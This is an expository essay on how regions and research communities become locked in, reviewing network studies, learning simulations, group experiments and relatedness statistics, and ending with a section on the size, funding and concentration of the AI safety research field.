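Nooteboom and colleagues (2007) tested this theory in *Optimal cognitive distance and absorptive capacity*, using the patents of firms in research alliances. Firms innovated most when their partners' technical knowledge was moderately different from their own, and difference helped more when exploring new fields than when improving existing products. Patents are a rough guide to how people think, and firms choose their partners, so the result is only moderate evidence for the theory.

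Cognitive distance can also shrink over the years, as Grabher's account of the Ruhr's managers suggests, so partners have less to teach each other. Closure probably speeds this up, since everyone in the group learns from the same people. A cluster could therefore lose much of its variety even if all its firms and ties remain.

### Networks of whole clusters

Joan Crespo, Raphaël Suire and Jérôme Vicente applied these ideas to entire clusters. Their 2012 working paper, *Lock-in or lock-out?*, proposed two measures of the network through which a cluster's organisations share knowledge.

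The first is how unequally ties are distributed among organisations. To measure this, researchers rank organisations from most to least connected and plot the number of ties against rank, both on logarithmic scales. A steep downward slope means that a few organisations have most of the ties.

The second is whether well-connected organisations link mainly to each other. For each organisation, they calculate the average number of ties its partners have, then check whether this average rises or falls with the organisation's own number of ties. In the network of seven people, Ann and Dee have three contacts each, and those contacts average two ties. The other five people have two contacts each, and their contacts average 2.6 ties. Having one more tie therefore goes with having contacts who average 0.6 fewer ties, which gives a score of −0.6. A positive score would mean that well-connected organisations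 mostly deal with one another.

Crespo and colleagues illustrate the measures with three invented networks, each with 33 organisations and 64 ties.

| Network | Steepness of the slope | Do well-connected organisations link mainly to each other? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | Neither way | Flexible, but weak at agreeing on a standard product |
| Closed core | 0.96 | Yes | Strong in its market, but prone to lock-in |
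| Open core | 1.06 | No | Strong in its market and able to change |

They associate lock-in with the closed core, where ties are distributed very unequally and the leading organisations deal mainly with one another. Such a core can agree on a technology and sell it widely, for the reasons Coleman gave. But small and new organisations have few ties to the core, so when the market declines, the leaders have few ways to learn what the newcomers are trying. In the open core, the leaders also work with organisations on the edge of the network.

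Some older research supports their assumption that unusual ideas start at the edge. Granovetter describes a study in which well-connected officials were the first to adopt safe public health programmes, while marginal officials were the first to adopt controversial ones. Its author thought central figures had more reputation to lose.

The published version of *Lock-in or lock-out?* (Crespo, Suire and Vicente, 2014) recommends diagnosing a region before supporting particular missing links. If its argument is right, a government that funds more collaboration of every kind may make lock-in worse, because much of the money could strengthen ties within the core. The recommendation seems sensible, but the argument rests on theory and invented examples, so it does not show that closed cores lead to decline.

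The Ruhr is also an awkward case for the second measure. If four steel groups all deal with one another, and each has ten suppliers with no other customer, the steel groups have 13 ties each and the suppliers have one. The score is about −0.8, which suggests an open core. Yet Grabher blamed a similar arrangement for functional lock-in. Crespo and colleagues could reply that they count only ties through which knowledge flows, and that a supplier working to a steelmaker's blueprint has little chance to pass on any of its own. A researcher applying the measure to a real cluster would therefore need to know whether knowledge flows through each tie and in which direction, and lists of partnerships rarely include this.

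## Simulations and experiments on connected groups

Burt could not fully establish whether wide networks gave managers good ideas or whether curious managers built wide networks. Simulations and laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who talks to whom. If groups of similar people work on the same problem and those with one pattern of contact settle on a poor answer more often, that pattern is probably the cause. Most of these studies test whether more communication makes a group settle on an answer too early.

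Researchers describe the choice as one between exploration (trying new possibilities) and exploitation (using and refining what already works). In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain. A steelmaker that adjusts a furnace sees the result within weeks, while a new product might pay off in ten years or never, and the profit might go to someone else. Competency traps are one result of this drift.

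### Slow learners

March simulated a company with 50 members and 30 yes-or-no facts about the world. Each member starts out, at random, right about some facts, wrong about others and undecided on the rest. The company also has a set of official beliefs, like a handbook, which starts out blank. In each period, members who disagree with the handbook may adopt its view. The company also revises the handbook towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the handbook.

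Eventually the members' beliefs all match the handbook, including some that are false. Members ended up knowing more when they were slow to accept the handbook, because the company could learn only from people who disagreed with it. The best results came when members changed their minds slowly and the company revised the handbook quickly. For any given average speed, a company with a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than one where everyone learned at the same speed. But the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no member had a reason to learn slowly.

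March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Once everyone agrees, no one is left to point out that the handbook is out of date, and it becomes no more accurate than guessing. Replacing about a tenth of the members in each period prevents this, even though the average newcomer knows less than the person who left. March warns that turnover helps less if the company recruits people who already agree with the handbook. In a cluster, a training college built for one trade probably supplies many such recruits.

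The fall to guessing depends on the assumption that nobody in the company ever observes the world directly, but real steelmakers can see their orders fall. The model also assumes that the company can tell which members know most. In the 1960s Ruhr, the people who seemed to know most had probably prospered from coal and steel, so a company that learned from them would have become more confident in the old industry.

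### Copying on a rugged problem

In March's model, members influence one another only through the handbook. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) gave each simulated person a set of contacts. People copied a contact who was doing better, or else tried a small change to their own solution. The problem they were solving was rugged, meaning it had several good solutions separated by worse ones, so a series of small improvements could stop at a solution that was not the best.

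A machine with one dial shows how this works. Ann and Ben want the best setting, but neither knows the scores in advance.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Ann starts at setting 1 and Ben at setting 5. In each round, each can move one step to a better setting. If they are in contact, whoever has the worse setting copies the other's last setting instead.

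| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, in contact | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben, in contact | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ann, alone | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben, alone | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Contact raises their average score in the first two rounds, but it also takes Ben off the slope that leads to the best setting. Then neither can reach it by small steps. If they work alone for three rounds and then compare results, both can score 11.

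In Lazer and Friedman's simulations of larger groups, well-connected groups also did better early and worse late. A researcher who stopped the simulation too soon would therefore recommend the wrong network, just as a region's good years can make close contact between its firms look harmless.

### Scientists choosing between two treatments

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect where people share evidence and never copy each other's choices. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers with a new treatment and an old one. They already know how well the old one works, so they learn something only when one of them tries the new one. At the start, researchers A, B, C and D put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D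 try the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but each trial has a 40% chance of giving the wrong result. The chance that both trials do so is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A bad result multiplies the odds that each researcher gives the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. After two bad results the odds are 0.86, which is a probability of 46%, and D gives up. The others started out less confident, so nobody tries the new treatment again or discovers the mistake.

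If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial. That trial might have gone badly too, so we need to compare the two arrangements over more trials. With these odds, the chance that bad results ever outnumber good ones by *k* is (2/3)^*k*. C gives up when bad results are one ahead, and D when they are two ahead. If neither hears about the other's trials, the chance that both eventually give up is 2/3 × 4/9, or about 30%. If all four share all their results, they abandon the new treatment when bad results are two ahead in total, and the chance of that is 4/9, or about 44%.

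Keeping C and D apart therefore makes it more likely that someone keeps using the better treatment. But A and B go on using the worse one until somebody tells them what the others found.

Zollman simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. In a ring, where people heard only from their two neighbours, groups were more likely to choose the better treatment than when everyone heard everything, but they took much longer. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people. For the six-person networks, the share of possible ties that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any tie would have split the group. Having one very central person made no difference beyond the extra ties this created.

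Philosophers and social scientists cited this result widely, but it holds only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with different numbers. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. In groups of ten, with each person treating 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

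Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting contact. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring did so every time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Few communities would accept such a delay to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

The effect is strongest when there are few researchers, each round adds little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. If two treatments differ by one patient in a thousand, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The effect matters more when the options differ a lot but evidence is scarce. Regional strategy may be such a case, because only a few people decide it and they may wait years to learn whether a slump is permanent. A region that never tries a second industry gets little evidence about how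 well that industry would do there, much as Zollman's researchers stop learning about a treatment once they all abandon it.

Even then, keeping people apart may not be the best remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that stubborn or curious researchers who keep testing an unpopular option can protect a group without anyone ignoring good data, as can a rule that requires more evidence before the group drops an option. They also cite simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which full communication did better once people were willing to try options they thought were worse.

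### Experiments with people

Early experiments with people gave the theory mixed support. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different answer was just as good. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

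*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people looked for the most rewarding spot on a map. Each person could see the results of the people they were connected to. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though the map had the features that were supposed to favour slow networks. Mason and Watts attribute this to how people chose between copying and exploring, which depended partly on the network and on how much better the best spot was than the others.

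An experiment with data scientists supported the simulations again. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes 16 competitions to find better solutions to a statistical modelling problem. Groups with slow networks did better in all of them, both on average and in the best solution anyone found. But participants could explore only in small steps, and a person who copied a solution lost the one they had been working on. These are nearly the rules of Lazer and Friedman's simulation, so the experiment shows that its prediction holds when people search in that way, but is weaker evidence that people usually search like that.

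In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students in Montpellier develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each player started with six ingredients, combined three at a time, and had 72 attempts. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients, which led to better remedies. Discoveries followed two separate lines, and players needed ingredients from both to get past the third step.

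Players worked in 24 groups of six. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every attempt. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first line | 50% | 91.7% |
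| Completed the second line | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Completed both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on. They found their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average, then made no further progress because switching to the other line would have lowered their scores at first. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both lines and then combined them, which no fully connected group did. If the arrangement made no difference, all seven successes would occur in the same type of group only about once in 200 experiments.

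Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Derex and Boyd also designed the task so that the best remedies required both lines. The experiment therefore shows how contact affects groups working on such problems, but not how common these problems are in practice.

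Too little contact would also prevent people from combining ideas. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018, *Divide and conquer*) found in a simulation that moderately divided populations made the most progress. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested a related idea with people and found that groups with intermittent contact did best overall. People could develop their own ideas between contacts and still learn from one another.

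Contact can also affect the search for facts and the search for explanations differently. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem that required gathering information and proposing theories. In densely clustered networks, people found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Something similar may have happened to Detroit's managers, who had plenty of figures on Japanese factories but mostly explained them in the same few ways.

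### Why the results disagree

Ruggedness alone does not determine which network does better, since Derex and Boyd used rugged problems, as Mason and Watts did, and got a different result. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to how people could move between solutions. On Mason and Watts's map, a person stuck at a mediocre spot could jump anywhere, and one lucky jump could lead the whole group to a better spot. In Derex and Boyd's remedy task, a player had to make several discoveries in sequence before the other line gave better results.

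What Ben gives up to copy Ann's setting matters for a similar reason. Contact does him no harm if he can keep his own place on the dial, and it harms the group only when he has to give up his own search. A firm that buys a competitor's product to study it loses little, but one that closes its research department to follow the competitor may lose its only chance of finding something better.

Variety is more valuable when people can combine solutions, because a line of work that is worse on its own may still supply a missing part. This is the clearest advantage of partial contact in Derex and Boyd's experiment. On the map, by contrast, people could not combine two mediocre spots into a good one.

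Whether slow or fast networks do better can depend on how people choose what to copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which slow networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, while fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. A solution takes time to become common, so one early success is presumably less likely to attract everyone at once.

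*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulated groups whose members could copy each other or work together on solutions that none of them would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently, and they did better in sparse networks than in dense ones. Groups that mostly collaborated did better in dense networks. Groups that collaborated first and copied later got the benefits of both. A fully connected group that collaborated for even one of ten rounds before copying outperformed a group connected in a line.

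Toyota's suppliers did their own design work, so they were probably collaborating with Toyota in this sense. The Ruhr's suppliers mostly worked from their customers' drawings. This difference may explain why close ties had such different effects in the two cases, but nobody has tested the simulation on either industry.

Researchers also measure success in different ways. *Copy or collaborate?* found that the strategy that produced the best single solution gave the worst average across the group. Similarly, March argued that firms that coordinate closely tend to do better on average but are less likely to produce the exceptional result needed to beat many rivals. Separate projects may therefore suit an industry that needs one breakthrough, while frequent contact suits one where most firms only need to be competent.

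### From an hour to several decades

These studies isolate one possible cause of cognitive lock-in, which is that people learn too quickly from the same few successes. They leave out most of what kept the Ruhr and Detroit from changing. Players in the remedy task had no steelworks, pension obligations or promises to unions to protect jobs. When a better solution appeared, they could switch to it in seconds, with no penalty except a few lower scores.

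Players also learned their scores after every attempt, whereas a steel company that expanded in 1972 needed years to learn that this was a mistake. Most of the problems stayed the same throughout the experiment, so these studies show how groups find a good solution but provide little evidence on whether they would notice if it stopped working. March's simulation with changing facts more closely resembles regional lock-in, but it has no human participants.

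People may change over time, as well as the problem they are solving. Derex and Boyd's 72 attempts, at 25 seconds each, took half an hour. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, point out that such experiments last a few hours at most, and they examined 571 experiments run over two years. In one of the three games they studied, players became less generous with experience. The behaviour of strangers in their first half-hour together may therefore be a poor guide to that of managers who have dealt with one another for 30 years. Those managers might collaborate better, but they have also had much longer to come to think alike.

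The experiments also don't show which real group corresponds to the group in the laboratory. A cluster of firms that watch one another closely resembles a fully connected group, but an industry with several such clusters in different countries looks more like Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, with each cluster corresponding to a pair. Akron's tyre makers improved the old kind of tyre while Michelin developed the radial in France, and drivers everywhere eventually got better tyres. In the experiment, a pair that had followed the less useful line could copy the other pair and share in the gains, but Akron's workers could not share in them because the new factories opened elsewhere.

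## Statistics on how regions enter new industries

Geographers have used records of jobs, exports and patents to follow many regions over decades, which experiments cannot do. The regions include places that nobody would pick for a case study. The records show which industries each region gained and lost and, in Sweden, who brought in the new ones.

### Related and unrelated variety

*Related variety, unrelated variety and regional economic growth* (Frenken, van Oort and Verburg, 2007) distinguishes two ways a region can be diverse. A region that makes cars, lorries, buses and tractors has related variety. Its firms can borrow ideas and workers from one another, but a slump in demand for vehicles could hit all four industries. A region with cars, cheese, insurance and printing has unrelated variety. Its firms have less to teach one another, but a slump in one industry need not hurt the rest.

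They measured both kinds with entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions (bits) needed to identify a randomly chosen worker's industry. Official statistics place every detailed industry within one broad sector. Let *P* be a sector's share of the region's jobs and *p* the share of one industry within it.

- Unrelated variety is the sum, over all sectors, of *P* × log₂(1/*P*).
- Related variety is the sum, over all sectors, of *P* × *H*, where *H* is the sum, over the industries in that sector, of (*p*/*P*) × log₂(*P*/*p*).

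Unrelated variety is the number of questions needed to find the worker's sector. Related variety is the average number of further questions needed to find the industry. Three regions, each with four industries of equal size, have the same total variety but different amounts of unrelated and related variety.

| Where the four industries belong | Unrelated variety | Related variety |
|---|---|---|
| All in one sector | 0 bits | 2 bits |
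| Two in each of two sectors | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each in its own sector | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In the middle row, each sector has half the jobs, so unrelated variety is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Identifying the industry within either sector then takes one more question.

Frenken and colleagues applied these measures to 40 Dutch regions. A region one standard deviation above the average in related variety in 1996 had job growth about 0.64 standard deviations higher over the next six years, other things being equal. This was the strongest link in their main model, and it held in every version they tried. Unrelated variety had no clear link with job growth. Regions with more related variety also had slower productivity growth, though this result depended on which years they included.

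Unemployment grew less in regions with more unrelated variety, as expected, but only in three of five versions of the model. The link almost disappeared when the period ended in 2001 instead of 2002. Data on forty regions over six years without a deep recession are a poor test of whether variety protects a region from shocks.

In theory, variety makes a region's losses smaller and more frequent but has less effect on its average loss over time. If every industry has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given decade, a region with one industry has a 5% chance of losing everything. A region with ten industries of equal size has a 40% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing most of them. These odds hold only if the industries fail independently, and Boschma points out that the collapse of one can bring down others that supply it.

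Related industries can also soften an economic shock. *The Principle of Relatedness* (Hidalgo, Balland and colleagues, 2018), a research review, reports that laid-off workers find suitable jobs more easily where related industries are nearby. Ideally, then, a region's industries would share skills but sell to different customers.

### How researchers measure relatedness

Official sectors are a rough guide to shared skills. *Agents of structural change* (Neffke, Hartog and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of web design and computer games, which serve different markets but need similar abilities. Other researchers have therefore inferred relatedness from what people and firms do, looking for products that the same countries export, technologies that appear on the same patents, or industries that exchange many workers.

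The worker-based measure divides the actual number of moves from one industry to another by the number we would expect if skills made no difference. Suppose 100,000 people in a country change industry, including 1,000 who leave shipbuilding and 5,000 who join makers of wind turbines. Turbine makers take 5% of all movers, so we expect them to take 50 of the shipbuilders. If they take 200, the score is 4. A score above 1 means the industries are related. If restaurants take 10,000 movers but only 40 shipbuilders, their score is 40/100 = 0.4, and the two industries count as unrelated.

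A second calculation measures how well an industry fits a region. If 12% of local jobs are in industries related to turbine making, compared with 4% nationally, the ratio is 3. Neffke and colleagues convert a ratio *x* to (*x* − 1)/(*x* + 1), which gives 0.5 here. A region with a third of the national share would score −0.5, and one with no related jobs would score −1.

People often change jobs without moving house, so two industries that happen to be in the same region may exchange many workers even if their skills differ. Neffke and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with two other measures, one based on what industries buy from each other and one on the official classification, and found similar results. Each measure has its own flaws, but all three are less likely to distort the results in the same way.

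### Which industries arrive and which leave

*How Do Regions Diversify over Time?* (Neffke, Henning and Boschma, 2011) followed manufacturing in 70 Swedish regions from 1969 to 2002. An industry was more likely to enter a region that already had related industries, and more likely to leave if it was unrelated to the others there. Regions changed a great deal over the period, but the industries within each one remained closely related.

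Hidalgo and colleagues review similar results for countries' exports, American cities' patents and countries' scientific research. In all three, places already active in many fields related to a new one were 8 to 20 times more likely to enter it than places active in few or none.

This is a large difference, but any particular related industry is still unlikely to appear. If an unrelated industry has a 0.5% chance of appearing within four years, a related one might have a 4% chance, so 24 out of 25 such industries would not appear. A regional government that picks one promising related industry and waits for it will usually be disappointed.

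Li and Neffke (2023), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, describe it as a commonly accepted fact that an industry's size and growth in a place depend partly on how much related activity is there. This does not prove that shared skills are the reason. A deep harbour can attract shipyards, steelworks and oil refineries to the same place even if none of them helps the others. Researchers can control for harbours, but not for local advantages they have no data on.

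The pattern also varies between places. Xiao, Boschma and Andersson (2018), in *Industrial Diversification in Europe*, found the pattern across 173 European regions between 2004 and 2012, but relatedness mattered less in regions with more capacity for innovation. According to Hidalgo and colleagues, it matters more in developing economies than in advanced ones. The places that most need a new industry may therefore depend most on the industries they already have.

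Such places had better prospects under an older theory, which held that a brand-new industry can settle almost anywhere because no region yet has the specialised workers, suppliers or colleges it will need. Boschma found some historical support, since new industries had started in a wide range of regions. But Boschma and Wenting later found that carmaking in Britain grew up where people already built coaches and bicycles, so even this new industry depended partly on older local skills.

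### Types of renewal

Several processes can renew a regional economy, and entry statistics record some of them better than others. *Towards a comprehensive understanding of new regional industrial path development* (Hassink, Isaksen and Trippl, 2019) brings together the types of process that researchers have proposed.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading | An existing industry takes in new knowledge and changes direction | A furniture district hires designers and starts selling under its own brands |
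| Branching | People use existing skills in a related industry | The Ruhr's environmental technology firms |
| Unrelated diversification | People combine kinds of knowledge that had little to do with each other | Weavers and surgeons develop artificial blood vessels |
| Importation | An established industry arrives from elsewhere | Opel's car factory in Bochum |
| Entirely new industry | An industry grows out of a new technology, discovery or business model | Carmaking in Detroit around 1900 |

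Martin and Sunley used "path creation" for the rise of any industry new to a region, while some later researchers use the term only for the last type in the table. The types overlap with the gradual changes Martin described, since importation adds a layer to the local economy and branching often recombines what is already there.

Entry statistics miss most upgrading. A firm that replaces its products, machines and customers may keep the same industry code, so the region appears not to have changed. The Basque Country, for example, was still specialised in metals after 40 years of successful renewal. Conversely, a factory that a foreign company opens and closes within five years counts as a new industry even if it leaves nothing behind.

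### Who brings unrelated industries

Neffke and colleagues used records of the whole Swedish workforce to study who changed 110 local economies between 1994 and 2010. By 2010, 23% of local industries were new, and 27% of those present in 1994 had disappeared. Most of this turnover was between related industries, so the underlying mix of skills changed slowly. At that rate, the average region would need more than 50 years to move one standard deviation away from its 1994 economy.

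Existing workplaces mostly reinforced what their region already did. They added jobs in industries that fitted the region well and cut jobs in industries that fitted poorly. When they switched industry, they tended to move to one that fitted the region better.

New workplaces did more to change the mix of industries, but the effect depended on who opened them. The table shows how well the new workplaces' industries fitted the region one year after opening, compared with all Swedish jobs in 1994. A figure of 22 means that 22% of the 1994 jobs were in industries that fitted their region no better.

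| Who opened the workplace | Average fit with the region (percentile) |
|---|---|
| Existing firm from the region | 59 |
| Existing firm from outside | 33 |
| Entrepreneur from the region | 32 |
| Entrepreneur from outside | 22 |

Entrepreneurs from outside the region brought the least related activities, but many of these did not last. About a fifth of all new workplaces survived for ten years. Workplaces owned by entrepreneurs were more likely to survive where there were many related jobs nearby, but Neffke and colleagues found no such link for workplaces that belonged to larger firms. After ten years, firms from outside had caught up with entrepreneurs as the main source of unrelated jobs and may have overtaken them.

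A larger firm can probably supply skills that the region lacks, as Toyota did in Fremont. Newcomers usually came from regions with more related industries than the ones they entered, which supports this explanation. But large firms may also choose their sites more carefully, in which case their survival would be weaker evidence of what they brought with them. Neffke and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with their data. They also excluded about 25,000 of the 60,000 businesses started by entrepreneurs, because they could not tell where the founders came from.

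Outsiders brought much of the novelty, but new workplaces of all kinds created only about a fifth as many jobs each year as existing ones that were growing. A region that wants jobs quickly may therefore do best by helping its existing firms, even though they are the least likely to broaden its economy.

This evidence makes the Ruhr mining companies' refusal to sell land look more harmful, because it kept out outside employers, which in Sweden at least were the most likely to bring lasting jobs in an unrelated industry. Sweden in the 1990s differed from a coal district in the 1960s, but outsiders probably mattered at least as much in the Ruhr, where local firms had few other skills.

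### Whether branching leads back to lock-in

A region's most likely way out of a declining industry is to branch into related ones, but this can lead to another narrow economy. A wool district might move easily into knitwear, then scarves, then blankets, and still depend on people buying woollens. Another might move from cloth to industrial fabrics, then airbags, then safety equipment for cars. Each of these steps also builds on the one before, but the last industry has different customers and needs some different skills.

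Neffke, Henning and Boschma found that over 30 years the Swedish region of Linköping gained industries closely related to its existing ones and lost those at the margins, so its industries had more and more in common. A narrow set of skills is easier to maintain, but it leaves a region fewer new industries to branch into. This is Grabher's trade-off between adaptation and adaptability at the level of a whole economy.

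Linköping does not seem to be typical. In the later Swedish data, regions on average became neither more nor less specialised between 1994 and 2010, and their industries became no more closely related. This counts against the idea that branching normally ends in lock-in. The averages probably stayed stable because existing firms narrow a region's economy while newcomers broaden it, and the two effects roughly balanced. If so, the risk of lock-in is greatest where something keeps newcomers out.

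A region could avoid the problem by entering unrelated industries, but such moves are rare. Hidalgo and colleagues cite an estimate by Pinheiro and others that countries go against the principle of relatedness in about 7% of cases, most often when they are moderately diversified. A country with very few industries may lack the means to enter a distant one, while a country with many already has something related to almost everything. Hidalgo and colleagues also cite Alshamsi and others, who found that always choosing the most related product is not the best strategy and that timing matters. An industry that is easy to enter may not help the region enter any others, while a harder one may be related to ten that the region could enter afterwards.

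Governments have a mixed record of moving regions into industries unrelated to their existing ones. Hidalgo and colleagues warn against "cathedrals in the desert", large projects such as Ghana's Volta River project in places without the skills to support them. But they also report that policy succeeded in moving Chinese regions into relatively unrelated industries. In Europe, research subsidies worked best for fields moderately related to a region's existing strengths. This resembles Nooteboom's finding that firms innovate most with partners moderately different from themselves.

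Almost all of this evidence is about whether an industry arrives or survives, and little of it is about whether the region ends up richer. A heavily subsidised factory can count as a successful entry and still cost more than it is worth. Neffke and colleagues say they studied the sources of structural change, not its consequences, and they leave the right balance between related and unrelated moves to later research. Boschma's preference for a mix of industries that share skills is consistent with the Dutch job figures, but nobody has shown how much unrelated variety a region should give up to get that mix.

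### Power, policy and institutions

Hassink and colleagues criticise this research for treating renewal as the work of local firms using local knowledge. They think it neglects governments, universities, foreign companies and people's expectations of the future. They also object that it covers how one industry helps another but ignores how industries compete, for instance for workers or political support.

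Germany's offshore wind industry is their main example. Relatedness explains part of its rise, because Germany already had turbine makers and the necessary technical knowledge, and the engineering company Siemens diversified into the field. But the federal government also created demand for offshore wind power and paid for research. Regions on the north German coast then developed the industry at different speeds, which relatedness alone would not have predicted. Their speed depended partly on how much initiative local policymakers and research institutes took.

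Researchers who use statistics have begun to answer this criticism by including institutions in their models. Hidalgo and colleagues report that relatedness matters more in coordinated economies, where firms, banks and unions settle much by negotiation, than in more market-based ones. The study of Chinese regions similarly measured the effect of policy. Hidalgo and colleagues also stress that researchers have often reproduced the basic result in different countries and with different data, which no collection of case studies can match.

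That defence is convincing for the general pattern, but it does not answer the objection about power. Databases do not record why an industry failed to arrive. A region where no electronics firm wanted to settle would look the same in the data as one where a steel company refused to sell land to an electronics firm. Shared skills make a new industry easier to start, but they can also give the old industry a reason to oppose it, as in the Ruhr. A new employer that needs welders, for example, threatens to hire them away from a shipyard.

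Combining the two approaches could make the search for lock-in more systematic. Researchers could use measures of relatedness to list the industries that a region could plausibly have entered, which is a start on identifying the feasible alternative that Liebowitz and Margolis's test requires. They could then first study the regions that gained far fewer of these industries than similar regions did. The shortfall could have many local causes, as with the regional part of a shift-share analysis, so they would still need to search the archives to find out who, if anyone, had kept the new industries away.

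## What is known about concentration and agreement in AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from accidents, misuse or loss of human control over AI systems. Their work includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and policy research on what governments and companies should do.

Official statistics have no industry code for AI safety, so nobody can track the field through job records as Neffke and colleagues did with Swedish industries. The evidence comes from volunteers' headcounts, publication counts, a few surveys and accounts from people in the field.

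### Where the researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author found organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety.

The list gives no locations, so it cannot show each city's share of the field, but the headquarters of the organisations on it rule out a single hub. Anthropic (40 technical staff), the testing organisation METR (31) and Goodfire (29), which studies how models work internally, are based in the San Francisco Bay Area and total 100 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30) and Apollo Research (19) are based in London and total 99. The Bay Area is probably the larger hub, because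 it also has more of the smaller organisations. Headquarters are only a rough guide to where people work, since Google DeepMind, for example, also has researchers in California.

Policy work looks more spread out. The largest employer on that list is the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 people.

Readers of the headcount said it undercounted or omitted some groups and overcounted others. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not 10, and noted that the list left out many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label. Someone at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. If most of the missing people are in universities and in China, the field is less concentrated than the list suggests.

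London and the Bay Area are also less separate than one might expect from the distance. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, UK AISI said it opened the office to hire people, work with its American counterpart and see more of other researchers.

### Funders and training programmes

Most non-profits in the field depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The article criticises a network that includes Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving.

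People move easily between funders, non-profits, companies and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude.

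Carlsmith led a team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a short version of those beliefs, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying people to investigate its own assumptions, but its employees may have been less likely than outsiders to reject them.

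The same group of donors pays for much of the training. The best-known programme, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The people who choose its mentors and students therefore have much influence over who enters the field and what they learn to work on.

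### Safety research inside AI companies

In the 2025 headcount, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90 technical safety researchers, or 15% of the total. The count is probably too low because it leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

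If the companies had 300 safety researchers and the rest of the headcount were right, they would employ 37% of the field. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so safety staff can be a small part of an AI company and still make up a large part of the field.

The companies' share of attention is larger than their share of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies contributed 383 of them, but other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than any university's. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors. Companies and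 universities wrote surprisingly few papers together, though people often moved between them.

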